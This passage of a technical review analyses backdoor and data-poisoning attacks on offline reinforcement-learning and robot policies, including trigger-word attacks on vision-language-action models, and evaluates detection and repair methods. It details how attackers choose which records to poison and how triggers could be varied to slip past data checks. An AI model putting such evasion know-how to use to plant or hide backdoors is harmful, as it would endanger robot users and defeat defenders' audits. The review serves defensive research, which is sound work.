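Larger robot policies are vulnerable too. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) modified 5 demonstration episodes, 10% of the data, for a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images. When an ordinary workshop object chosen as the trigger was in view, the arm dropped the item it was lifting in up to 10 of 10 trials. Without the trigger, the policy completed up to 10 of 10 normal tasks. Because the attack worked on physical robots with ordinary objects as triggers, it addresses one doubt about Hopper-style attacks, which require the attacker to somehow falsify joint readings.

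*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a dataset attack on smolVLA, a model that receives camera images, joint positions and a written instruction and outputs several actions at a time. The trigger is a made-up word at the start of the instruction, and in the poisoned episodes every action is the same fixed joint position. Like the BAFFLE tests on decision transformers, the attack replaces the actions of whole episodes, but its trigger word stays in the instruction throughout, so the training conditions match those at deployment.

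By contrast, *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) attacks models of this kind by controlling their training, as a company that trains models for customers could. Like TrojanTO, it does not show how much of a dataset an attacker would need to poison.

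## How much data must be poisoned, and whether normal performance reveals it

BAFFLE's usual poison rate, 10% of transitions, is the lowest that Gong and colleagues tried. They trained the nine algorithms on each of the four tasks with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the transitions poisoned, and compared the agents' clean returns with those of clean agents. Clean return tended to fall as the rate rose, so they settled on 10% and tested the trigger only at that rate. Their results show how much data can be poisoned before the policy gets noticeably worse, but not how little is enough to plant a backdoor.

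### Replacing records and adding them

BAFFLE normally overwrites existing records, but Gong and colleagues also tried adding the poisoned records to the original log. The table gives the average fall in clean return across the nine algorithms at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Task | Poison replaces records | Poison added to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 0.3% |
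| Walker2d | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| CARLA | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Adding poisoned records to the dataset lowered clean return about as much as replacing normal records with them. Over all four tasks and all four poisoning rates, the two methods differed by only 0.9% on average. Most of the damage must therefore come from the poisoned records themselves, probably because the network uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary states. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the agent seeing fewer normal records, but adding poison removes none. They prefer replacement because a larger dataset is easier to recognise as altered.

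The two methods may also have used different shares of poison. The paper doesn't specify whether its percentages refer to the size of the log before or after the poisoned records are added. If they refer to the original size, a nominal 10% adds 200,000 records to Hopper's 2 million, which makes the poison 9.1% of the new log. A nominal 40% would make it 28.6%.

Much of the Hopper figure comes from one agent, BEAR, which lost about 35% of its clean return there and so contributes roughly 4 of the 9.6 points. Gong and colleagues report losses below 6.1% in every other case. They suggest that BEAR's results on Hopper vary a lot anyway. That is plausible, but a single training run can't show whether the poison or chance caused the loss.

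### From percentages to records

How the 200,000 poisoned Hopper steps are spread matters as much as their number. Dai and colleagues count 3,213 trajectories in their copy of the Hopper dataset, averaging about 620 steps each. If an attacker poisons 10% of the steps at random, an average trajectory contains about 62 poisoned ones. Even a 100-step trajectory has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing none.

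Nearly every trajectory in BAFFLE's log is therefore altered, so the attacker must be able to edit the whole file, not just contribute trajectories to a shared log. A contributor who supplied a fifth of the trajectories would have to poison half of their own steps to poison 10% of all steps, and the other four fifths of the trajectories would stay clean.

Contributors are more likely to poison whole trajectories, as Dai et al. and Wang et al. did in their versions of BAFFLE. On Hopper, 321 trajectories make up 10% of the total and contain about as many records as Gong et al. altered.

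### CS-GBA: choosing which records to poison

CS-GBA, which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, poisons 5% of transitions instead of BAFFLE's 10%. It differs from BAFFLE in how it picks transitions, what trigger it uses, and where the bad actions come from. The attacker needs the whole dataset but not the simulator.

To pick the records, the attacker trains a value network on the clean log and calculates each record's temporal-difference error:

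error = | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the network's value estimate for a logged step and the estimate implied by the reward and the next state. For illustration, suppose the network values a Hopper step at 349, the reward is 2.9 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the next state is worth 350, the second estimate is 349.4 and the error is 0.4. If the robot stumbled and the next state is worth only 150, the second estimate is about 151 and the error is nearly 200. The attacker poisons the 5% of records with the largest errors, which is 50,000 records in a log of a million.

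Zhao and colleagues take the idea from prioritised experience replay, an online training method that repeats high-error records more often because they change the value network most. The analogy is loose because the attacker measures the error of the original record and then changes its state, action and reward. The poisoned record keeps only the next state and the readings that the trigger doesn't cover, so its own error may be quite different.

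The trigger is the mismatch described earlier, with a single reading set to its 95th percentile. The attacker chooses the reading by calculating how strongly each pair of readings in the clean log is correlated. About one ordinary record in twenty has a value at least as high as the trigger's, so a check on the range of each reading would not detect it.

To get the bad action, the attacker starts from the logged one and repeatedly moves it a small distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value:

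a ← a − η · ∇Q(s̃, a), kept within the allowed torques

where s̃ is the state with the trigger, ∇Q is the slope of the value estimate with respect to the action, and η is a small step size. After a few steps the action is worse according to the network but still close to something a sensible policy did. The network learned from clean data only, so its estimates at s̃ are extrapolations, and the action that it rates worst there may not be very harmful in the simulator.

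The paper is inconsistent on two details. Its text gives each poisoned record the maximum reward, but its algorithm uses the 75th percentile, as BAFFLE does. The difference may not matter much for CQL, IQL and BCQ, since they tend to copy the logged actions, but a log with 50,000 identical maximum rewards is much easier to spot. The abstract also says the gradient comes from the victim's value network, while the method section uses a substitute that the attacker trains, which is the only one of the two available to an attacker who has just the data.

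### 5% against BAFFLE's 10%

Zhao and colleagues compared CS-GBA at 5% poisoning with their own re-run of BAFFLE at 10%, using D4RL's "medium" datasets. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the return with the trigger at every 10th step.

| Task | Algorithm | BAFFLE, 10% of transitions | CS-GBA, 5% of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,402 → 1,336 | 3,430 → 452 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,227 → 511 | 1,429 → 141 |
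| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,052 → 1,081 | 2,035 → 372 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 4,695 → 2,944 | 4,726 → 2,873 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 4,641 → 3,367 | 4,672 → 2,395 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 4,591 → 3,569 | 4,607 → 3,288 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 → 29 | 1,941 → 33 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 → 37 | 1,057 → 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 → 2,043 | 2,174 → 1,139 |

CS-GBA's advantage over BAFFLE on Walker2d depends on how often the trigger appears. With CQL and a trigger at every 20th step, the return is 3,166 under CS-GBA and 3,234 under BAFFLE, so the advantage nearly vanishes. The same CS-GBA policy earned only 452 when the trigger appeared at every 10th step, plausibly because the walker can recover from one bad action if 19 normal steps follow, but not if only nine do.

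Zhao and colleagues compared CS-GBA with BAFFLE on six schedules for each combination of task and algorithm, 54 comparisons in all. Returns were lower under CS-GBA in 42 of them, but the difference exceeded 10% of BAFFLE's figure in only 16, and 11 of those were on Walker2d. With CQL on HalfCheetah, returns under the two attacks were within 5% of each other on every schedule. The paper gives each return as a single figure with no measure of spread, so differences of a few percent mean little.

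The Hopper rows do not repeat Gong and colleagues' experiment, which used Hopper's medium-expert log. Zhao and colleagues also wrongly describe the medium logs as a mixture of expert and weaker trajectories.

### Which parts of CS-GBA matter

The comparison with BAFFLE changes the poisoning rate, choice of records, trigger and actions all at once, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced one part at a time, with CQL as the victim. The table again gives the clean return and the return with the trigger at every 10th step. "Inverted" actions come from a policy trained to minimise return, as in BAFFLE.

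| Version | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, top 5% by error | 3,430 → 452 | 4,726 → 2,873 | 1,941 → 33 |
| Random 5% of records | 3,485 → 2,972 | 4,796 → 3,310 | 1,989 → 1,031 |
| BAFFLE's median trigger | 3,195 → 2,741 | 4,702 → 3,304 | 978 → 32 |
| Inverted actions | 3,284 → 994 | 4,712 → 2,281 | 997 → 33 |
| Records ranked between 5% and 10% | 3,087 → 1,580 | 4,712 → 3,345 | 1,820 → 47 |
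| Top 10% by error | 2,382 → 213 | 4,696 → 3,106 | 937 → 34 |

On this schedule, the choice of records and the trigger matter most. Poisoning a random 5% of records barely lowers the triggered return on Walker2d, even with the new trigger and the new actions. The evidence for searching for nearby bad actions is weaker, because the search helped on Walker2d but did less damage than the older inverted actions on HalfCheetah.

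The ranking changes under other trigger schedules. With a trigger at every 20th step on Walker2d, the complete version of CS-GBA left a return of 3,166. Using the median trigger or the inverted actions that CS-GBA had replaced did more damage, leaving 3,021 and 2,802. With a 20-step burst, poisoning random records left 1,803 and poisoning the chosen ones left 1,791. The top 5% of records did more damage than the next 5% in 13 of 18 comparisons. This is a tendency rather than the quick drop in influence outside the top 5% that Zhao and colleagues conclude. On Hopper with a trigger at every 20th step, the next 5% lowered the return to 810 and the top 5% only to 1,377.

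The method's strengths and weaknesses may have the same cause. Nobody has checked which records it selects, but those with large errors probably include many stumbles and recoveries, because the value changes suddenly at those steps. Poisoning them would teach the policy to act badly in the postures that follow an earlier bad action. This would matter much more when the next trigger arrives before the robot has regained its balance. Poisoning these records would also remove the examples that teach the policy to recover in ordinary use, which would explain why poisoning the top 10% cut Walker2d's clean return to 2,382, while BAFFLE's random 10% left it at 3,402.

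### The collapse on Hopper

When Zhao and colleagues poisoned the top 10% of Hopper's records, CQL's clean return fell to 937, less than half its normal level. Poisoning 10% with BAFFLE lowered it almost as much, to 951.

Of the seven CQL agents trained on poisoned Hopper logs, four had clean returns between 937 and 997, and three between 1,820 and 1,989. Clean return on this task seems to drop suddenly when the poisoning rate is too high, the trigger value too common or the poisoned actions too extreme, so a user cannot rely on a gradual decline as a warning.

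The lower figure is also close to the 1,000 points a Hopper earns by standing still for a whole episode, so the damaged policies may have learned to stand instead of hop. A robot that hopped well for a third of the episode and then fell would earn a similar total, but a tester can easily tell the two cases apart by also recording how long each episode lasts.

IQL's clean return on Hopper was 1,006 under BAFFLE and 1,057 under CS-GBA, close to the 951 that Zhao and colleagues call a collapse for CQL. BCQ earned more than 2,150 from the same kinds of log. Zhao and colleagues do not apply the same test to their own IQL result, and they report no clean IQL agent that would show whether IQL collapsed too.

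### What an ordinary performance test can detect

An ordinary test runs the policy without the trigger and compares its return with an expected value. This works well against poisoning that uses no trigger, such as He and colleagues' attack, which alters actions in the dataset. Even when they chose the actions to replace at random, CQL's score on Hopper fell from 106.8 to 31.5. The test also catches an attacker who uses too much poison for the task, as on Hopper.

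A backdoor of moderate size can easily go undetected. Suppose a careful team trains all nine algorithms on BAFFLE's poisoned dataset and keeps the one with the highest clean return. The table shows what the team would get on each task, based on the returns Gong and colleagues reported.

| Task | Best clean agent | Best agent from the poisoned log | The same agent with a 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
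| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,578 (PLAS-P) | 825 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,706 | 4,700 (CQL) | 1,710 |
| Walker2d | 3,596 | 3,507 (CQL) | 1,656 |
| CARLA | 440 | 420 (IQL) | 379 |

PLAS-P is an offline algorithm that searches for actions in a compressed space learned from the logged data. On Hopper, the best poisoned agent scored slightly higher than the best clean one. The largest gap is 4.5%, in CARLA, where the best poisoned agent has almost no backdoor. Comparing only the best agents makes the damage hard to see because it excludes agents like BEAR that the poison visibly harmed.

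Gaps of this size are also smaller than the ordinary variation between experiments. Gong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained agents on Walker2d's medium log with 10% of transitions poisoned by BAFFLE. BCQ's clean return was 2,883 in one study and 29% lower, at 2,052, in the other. IQL's was 1,629 and 1,227. Gong and colleagues attribute an average loss of only 3.0% on this task to the poison, so a tester who compared a policy with a published score could not detect it.

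Much higher poisoning rates can also go unnoticed. When Dai and colleagues poisoned half of all trajectories with a fixed target action, decision transformers kept 97.2% of their normal return on Hopper, 94.5% on HalfCheetah and 93.3% on Walker2d. On Hopper, the trigger produced the target action 96.0% of the time. The return on Walker2d fell to 54.2% of normal when they poisoned 70% of trajectories. Evidently the untouched trajectories were enough for the network to learn the task, and it learned the response to the trigger separately.

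The same holds for behaviour cloning under a clean-label attack, which leaves the logged actions unchanged. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* describes adding a 3-by-3-pixel red patch to frames where the logged action was "gas". With the patch on 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, the policy chose "gas" nearly every time the patch appeared. When the policy was tested without the patch, its average reward stayed roughly stable until 70% to 80% of the "gas" frames were patched, which is about a third of the dataset. It collapsed at 100%, which makes sense because the policy had then seen no examples of "gas" without the patch. Between 2.31% and about a third of the data, the backdoor works almost perfectly and an ordinary test does not reveal it. These results are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than most of the figures for the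 walking robots.

Running more test episodes does little to reveal the backdoor, even if the trigger occasionally appears by accident. For example, if BAFFLE's backdoor activated whenever each of the three trigger readings was within one percentile of its median, and the readings varied independently, the chance of activation at any one step would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. A test of 100 episodes of 1,000 steps would then contain about one accidental activation. One bad action in 100,000 steps would have no measurable effect on the average return, since even 20 activations in every HalfCheetah episode lowered it by only 12.9%.

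The test also needs a reference score, which the owner of a private log usually lacks. On D4RL, published scores show that 951 is poor for Hopper. Someone who trained a policy for a new robot on a purchased dataset might blame an equally poor result on a hard task or a bad choice of algorithm. The returns recorded in the log are a rough substitute, because an offline policy should seldom do much worse than the behaviour it learned from. But an attacker who alters rewards can also alter those returns.

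### Poison rates and what they count

Published poison rates run from 0.0006% to 90%, but they are shares of different things, so they do not form a single scale.

| Attack | Quoted rate | Share of what | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues | 10% | transitions in the victim's log (200,000 on Hopper) | the whole log |
| BAFFLE, re-run by Wang and colleagues | 10% | episodes in the victim's log | whole episodes |
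| BAFFLE-style, Dai and colleagues | 10% to 90% | trajectories in the victim's log (321 to 2,892 on Hopper) | whole trajectories |
| CS-GBA | 5% | transitions in the victim's log (50,000 of a million) | the whole log |
| UBA-ORL | 10% to 15% | episodes in the victim's log, including harmless-looking camouflage | whole episodes, and a later request to delete some |
| Patch on "gas" frames | 2.31% | frames in the victim's log | images only, with actions unchanged |
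| TrojanTO | 0.3% | ten trajectories, which never enter the victim's log | the trained model's weights |
| SleeperNets | 0.001% and 0.0006% | experience gathered during online training | the training process as it runs |

The lowest poisoning rates come from an attacker who can watch the victim learn. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes an online attack that skips poisoning whenever the trigger already works every time. The victim learned the backdoor early in training, so the attacker needed to alter only 0.001% of the experience on the Atari game Breakout and 0.0006% on a Bitcoin trading task. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset must choose the amount in advance, without knowing when the victim will have learned the backdoor, and so has a reason to poison more than necessary.

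No published test has lowered BAFFLE's poisoning rate below 10% while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence is CS-GBA's version that poisons randomly chosen records. With 5% of records poisoned, Walker2d's score fell from 3,485 to 2,972 when the trigger appeared every 10th step, and to 1,803 after a 20-step burst. Poisoning a random 5% of records can therefore still plant a damaging backdoor on at least one task, and no experiment supports treating a log as safe below 10%.

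## Searching the data and the trained network for a trigger

A poisoned policy can perform as well as a clean one in ordinary tests, so the owner of a suspect log or policy has to look for the trigger. Gong and colleagues tried three detection methods designed for image classifiers on BAFFLE, and all three failed in most cases. Simpler checks on the raw log might work better, but nobody appears to have tested them.

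### Three methods from image classification

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In the usual backdoor attack on a classifier, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them all the same false label, the target class. For example, the attacker adds a sticker to images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit".

Activation clustering looks for such images in the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe these steps:

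1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns examples to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres.
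5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even from clean data. The best test in their experiments was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have it classify that cluster. The retrained network still classifies genuine speed limit signs as speed limits, but it classifies the doctored stop signs as stop signs. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation, and it works because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30.

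Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean data with 99.97% accuracy on a set of handwritten digits in which 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the raw images reached only 58.6%. Activation clustering requires the training data and its labels, but no trusted clean data.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced, start from the same kind of activations, also grouped by label. The user finds the direction v in which a group's activations vary most and gives each example x the score

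score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the example's activations and R̄ is the group's average. If the poison lies far from the clean data, it dominates v and gets the highest scores. The user removes the top scorers and retrains. The number to remove is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the user has to guess.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. With 10% poison, the guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart. The method can also succeed at smaller distances, but the proof does not cover them.

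Neural Cleanse examines the trained network and doesn't need the data that the attacker altered. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest trigger that sends every clean image to a given label y:

minimise loss(y, f(g(x))) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, g(x) is the image with a candidate trigger written over it, |m| is the size of the trigger's mask, and λ is the weight given to that size. The search is repeated for every label. A backdoor is a shortcut to its target label, so that label should need an unusually small trigger. Suppose the median trigger size across labels is 80, the median absolute deviation is 10, and one label needs a trigger of size 12. That label's anomaly index is (80 − 12) / (1.4826 × 10) = 4.6, and anything above 2 counts as suspicious. In the reported tests, all six poisoned networks scored above 3, and the clean ones scored below 2.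 The method needs the network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and a list of possible labels.

### How the three methods did on BAFFLE

Gong and colleagues had no labels to group by, so they clustered the activations of normal and triggered observations together. They treated a cluster as poisoned if it held less than 35% of the records. For spectral signatures, they set the number of records to remove at 1.2 times the number of poisoned records, which a real user would not know.

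The table shows how well activation clustering found the poisoned records, measured by F1 score and averaged over five repetitions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged).

| Task | Behaviour cloning | TD3+BC | BCQ | IQL | CQL | Average of all nine algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
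| HalfCheetah | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Walker2d | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| CARLA | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Spectral signatures averaged 0.10 on Hopper, 0.08 on HalfCheetah and 0.22 on Walker2d. Their average on CARLA was about 0.26, judging by the published average for both methods.

When 10% of a log is poisoned, flagging every record gives an F1 of 0.18, and removing a random 12% gives 0.11. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, both methods' average scores were no better than the score from flagging every record.

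On CARLA, however, clustering found the poisoned data almost perfectly with three of the algorithms and fairly well with behaviour cloning. Gong and colleagues suggest that a white patch is easier to identify because it contrasts strongly with the pixels around it. On Walker2d, clustering worked well with CQL, and spectral signatures reached 0.68 with IQL.

Someone who holds the log can train several algorithms on it and needs only one to expose the poison, so the exceptions matter. It is hard to know which one has succeeded, because k-means returns two clusters even when neither isolates the poisoned data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues checked suspect clusters by averaging their images, which made the sticker visible. Averaging the images in the CARLA cluster should likewise show a white corner. For a robot, one could instead look for readings that are constant throughout the cluster.

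The clustering result for IQL on CARLA may also help explain why the backdoor barely worked there. Clustering scored 0.94, but it should have failed if the network had hardly responded to the patch. IQL trains separate value and policy networks, however, and Gong and colleagues do not specify which one supplied the activations. The value network may have responded to the patch while the policy network did not.

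Some of the published figures do not fit the stated procedure. With behaviour cloning on Walker2d, clustering had 10.0% precision and 78.9% recall. If a tenth of the tested records were poisoned, as in the log, clustering must have flagged about 79% of all tested records, although the rule allows it to flag only clusters containing less than 35% of them. The spectral result for PLAS-P on the same task implies that the method removed about five times as many records as were poisoned, although the limit was 1.2 times as many.

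Neural Cleanse identified none of the nine poisoned agents on Hopper or HalfCheetah, and one of nine on both Walker2d and CARLA.

### Why classifier methods struggle with policies

Activation clustering relies on the network using different features to assign the same label to clean and poisoned examples, such as ordinary speed limit signs and doctored stop signs. Training doesn't require the network to learn other differences among speed limit signs, so the most obvious division within that label is between clean and poisoned examples.

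A walking policy has no such group. Its output changes continuously with its posture, so the network has to distinguish a foot on the ground from a foot in the air. When k-means divides all the activations in two, it may only separate two phases of the stride. Spectral signatures have the same problem, because the direction of greatest variation may be the rhythm of the gait. The HalfCheetah results fit this explanation. With BEAR, IQL and offline soft actor-critic, clustering had a precision of 10.0%, the same as the share of poison in the log.

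The 35% rule is also unreliable. It would have flagged two of the clean digit classes that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested, because both split 30/70.

Gong and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's failure against BAFFLE to the lack of a single target action to search for, since BAFFLE's weak policy chooses a different bad action in each state. Neural Cleanse might do better against an action-level backdoor if the user treated each candidate action as a label, but Hopper's three continuous torques allow an unlimited number of candidates.

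Detection can fail even when the attack has a target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering activations can fail when the trigger is as small as a single pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. Each test included 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images per test, but in most tests none of those were poisoned.

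### Exact repeats in the log

The checks in this subsection and the next are based on untested reasoning. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried them on a poisoned offline reinforcement learning log.

Because BAFFLE's poisoned records all share the same trigger readings and reward, the simplest check is to count how often each exact value occurs in each column. If the log uses single-precision numbers, there are about four million possible values between 3 and 4 alone, so even two million records rarely share one. A user can then see whether the repeated values occur in the same records.

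Raw-image clustering failed because it relies on large differences between groups, and BAFFLE's medians are too ordinary to create one. Counting instead detects suspiciously many records with the same values, however ordinary those values are, so the failure of clustering is little evidence against it. Counting should also work on Zhao and colleagues' CS-GBA, where 50,000 of the log's million records share one reading and one reward.

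Some repeated values have harmless causes. A simulator may cut off velocities at a limit, and a task that gives a reward only at the goal has nearly constant rewards everywhere else. In CARLA, an overexposed sky might put identical white pixels in the corner of many images. A repeated value is therefore a reason to inspect the records, and it is much stronger evidence of a trigger if those records also contain unusual actions.

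### Readings and records that do not fit together

A trigger that breaks correlations, as CS-GBA's does, should stand out in a model of how the readings vary together. For two readings x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, a standard measure of how unusual the pair is (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If two standardized readings x and y have a correlation ρ of 0.95, and the attacker sets x to its 95th percentile, 1.64, in a record where y is at its average, 0, the pair's squared Mahalanobis distance d² is about 28. If the readings follow a bell curve, only about one clean pair in a million is as unusual. With the same x and a matching y of 1.56, d² is an unremarkable 2.7. The check depends on a strong correlation, because at ρ = 0.5 the altered pair's d² is only 3.6, and about one clean pair in six exceeds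 that. Real gaits do not follow a bell curve, so a better version would train a model to predict each reading from the others and flag large errors.

The log's structure offers further checks:

- **Next states.** If the log stores next states in their own column, each should equal the following record's state, except where an episode ends. An attacker who edits only the states leaves a mismatch at nearly every poisoned record, and the next-state column still holds the original readings.
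- **Rewards.** Hopper's reward follows from its forward speed and torques, so a user can recompute it. BAFFLE's fixed 75th percentile will rarely match.
- **Consequences of actions.** A poisoned record pairs a ruinous action with the state that followed a sensible one. Someone with the right version of the simulator can put Hopper in the logged state, apply the logged torques and compare the result with the logged next state.

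Without a simulator, the user could train a model on the log to predict next states. But a flexible model trained on the poisoned records may learn that bad torques do no harm when the trigger is present, and then its predictions would not reveal the backdoor. Training the model on a trusted part of the log would avoid this.

### Noisy triggers and other changes the attacker could make

An attacker who expects defenders to search the data for exact repeats could vary the trigger slightly from record to record. Gong and colleagues tested whether an approximate trigger still activates the backdoor by adding random noise to the trigger they showed to trained policies. Return fell by an average of 31.0% with the exact trigger and 30.4% with the noisy one.

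Individual agents varied more. The drop for IQL on Walker2d shrank from 34.7% to 15.9%, while the drop for behaviour cloning grew from 59.0% to 72.9%. The text describes a trigger at every 20th step, but most of the CARLA figures for the exact trigger match the published results for the 20-step burst. The average therefore mixes schedules, but this affects the comparison only if the figures for the noisy trigger come from a different schedule.

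The policies in this test learned from exact triggers, so the result does not show that training on a log with noisy triggers would produce an equally effective backdoor. The result makes this likely, though, because the networks evidently responded to a region of values around the trigger.

Adding small noise to the trigger would defeat a search for exact repeats but leave a dense cluster in the data. If every altered reading stayed within one percentile of its median, the 200,000 poisoned Hopper records would fall in a region expected to hold about 16 clean ones, assuming that the readings vary independently. Even if correlations between the readings raised that number to several thousand, the excess would be obvious. To hide it, the attacker would have to spread the trigger over a much wider range, which would make it harder for the policy to distinguish the trigger from ordinary states.

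The attacker could also vary the rewards without weakening the attack much, since the altered actions are usually enough to plant the backdoor. False next states are harder to correct, because that takes a simulator or a good model of the robot, which BAFFLE's attacker does not have. An attacker with one could log real falls, and the earlier two-action example suggests that conservative algorithms would copy those too. Such records would pass the check on consequences, so the check is most useful against an attacker who has only the log.

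### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Several detectors look for backdoors by running the policy. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) covers two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, and it searches for moves that activate the backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the same search as a planning problem. It gives the opponent a reward of −r whenever the suspect agent earns r, and tries to find the sequence that maximises the opponent's total reward, using as few simulated games as possible.

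Both methods need the policy and a simulator, but not the training data. In *Plan2Cleanse*, any sequence that causes a low return counts as a trigger. A good search may also find ordinary weaknesses in the policy, so the defender also has to test the sequence on a clean agent.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two other detectors, BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024), which reconstruct a trigger without knowing the attack in advance. It criticises both for relying on unusual rewards, which some backdoors do not produce.

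A similar search might work for Hopper. A tester with a simulator could look for the three readings and replacement values that lower the return most. There are 165 ways to choose three of Hopper's eleven readings and 680 ways to choose three of Walker2d's seventeen, so trying every set of three readings is feasible. No published work appears to have done this for an offline policy.

Other detectors monitor the policy while it is in use. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) explains that the trigger is hard to find in the observations because the defender does not know what it looks like, and an attacker can build it from values that are normal for the environment but almost never occur together. BAFFLE's three medians nearly fit this description. The 2024 paper's detector therefore examines the network's activations, which requires access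 to the network's internals.

BehaviorGuard needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions, plus records of clean runs. At each step, it computes

drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in the clean runs. If an action normally has a probability of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and suddenly gets 0.95, it alone adds 24.5 to the score. Yu and colleagues combine the average drift over a run with the share of steps that have rare drift values, and flag the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs. About one clean run in twenty will therefore raise a false alarm.

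The BehaviorGuard paper reports that backdoors change the distribution of drift even when no trigger is present. If that holds for offline policies, BehaviorGuard could expose a backdoor that an ordinary performance test misses. However, its score assumes a short list of possible actions. TD3+BC outputs a single set of continuous torques for Hopper, without probabilities, so the method would need a new score for such policies.

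*PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a detector on individual steps, using trajectories from both clean and backdoored policies, including the first four steps after each trigger. A defender would need examples of backdoored behaviour to train it. In the paper's two-player games, the backdoored agent is a rule that switches from a normal policy to a failing one when the trigger appears. This is a fair test of a behaviour-based detector, but a policy trained on poisoned data holds both behaviours in one network and may switch between them less sharply.

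No published work appears to test any of these detectors on a policy trained offline. Yu and colleagues mention BAFFLE in their review of attacks, but in their experiments the attacker controls the training.

### File hashes and dataset audits

A hash function turns a file into a short string, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish the hash of each release so that users can check their downloads. A match shows that the download is the file the owner released, but not that the release was clean, since the owner may be the attacker. The hash must also be published somewhere the attacker cannot edit, because anyone who replaces the file on a download page may be able to replace the hash beside it.

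A hash of the dataset does not protect against Dai and colleagues' TrojanTO, which alters the trained model, not the dataset. To detect that change, the user would need a hash of the model's weights from whoever trained it. If the data is simulated and the generation script is public, the user can run a stronger check than a hash by generating a new log and comparing its statistics with those of the downloaded dataset.

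Dataset auditing instead tests whether somebody trained a policy on a particular log. *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues) is designed for data owners who suspect that others have used their data without permission. The auditor first trains a network to predict the cumulative reward that follows each state and action in the log, and then trains several policies on the same log. Next, the auditor gives the suspect policy the log's states and records the actions it chooses. If the predicted rewards for those actions fall within the range of the auditor's own policies, the auditor concludes that the suspect policy learned from the log. The method needs the log and the ability to query the policy, but no simulator. It was more than 95% accurate, with false positive rates below 2.88%.

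An audit could identify which policies learned from a log after someone has found poison in it, but an audit cannot show whether the log contains poison. Du and colleagues did not test whether an audit can distinguish a policy trained on the poisoned version of a log from one trained on the original. This may be difficult because the two versions share 90% of their records.

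## Repairing a policy by fine-tuning, pruning or filtering its inputs

An owner who suspects a backdoor but cannot tell which records are poisoned may still want to repair the policy. The usual methods are to continue training on trusted data (fine-tuning), remove parts of the network (pruning), or clean each observation before the policy receives it (input filtering). Researchers have tested all three on offline policies, and their results for fine-tuning differ. BAFFLE's backdoors remained after fine-tuning, but it was the best defence that Dai and colleagues tried against TrojanTO.

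### Why clean data may not correct a backdoor

Clean data contains no triggered states, so fine-tuning never measures how wrong the policy is there. Suppose one torque of a simplified policy is

π(s) = f(s) + b · t(s)

where f(s) is the normal torque, t(s) is a unit in the network that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a weight learned from the poison. With f(s) = 0.42 and b = −1.42, the torque is 0.42 without the trigger and −1.00 with it. Each training step changes b in proportion to the policy's error multiplied by t(s). On clean records t(s) is always 0, so b stays at −1.42 however long the training lasts.

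Real networks rarely have a separate unit for the trigger. The units that respond to it usually also respond to ordinary states, so training on clean data shifts their weights and can weaken the backdoor as a side effect. The size of this effect depends on how much the backdoor and normal behaviour overlap in the network.

### The tests on BAFFLE and TrojanTO

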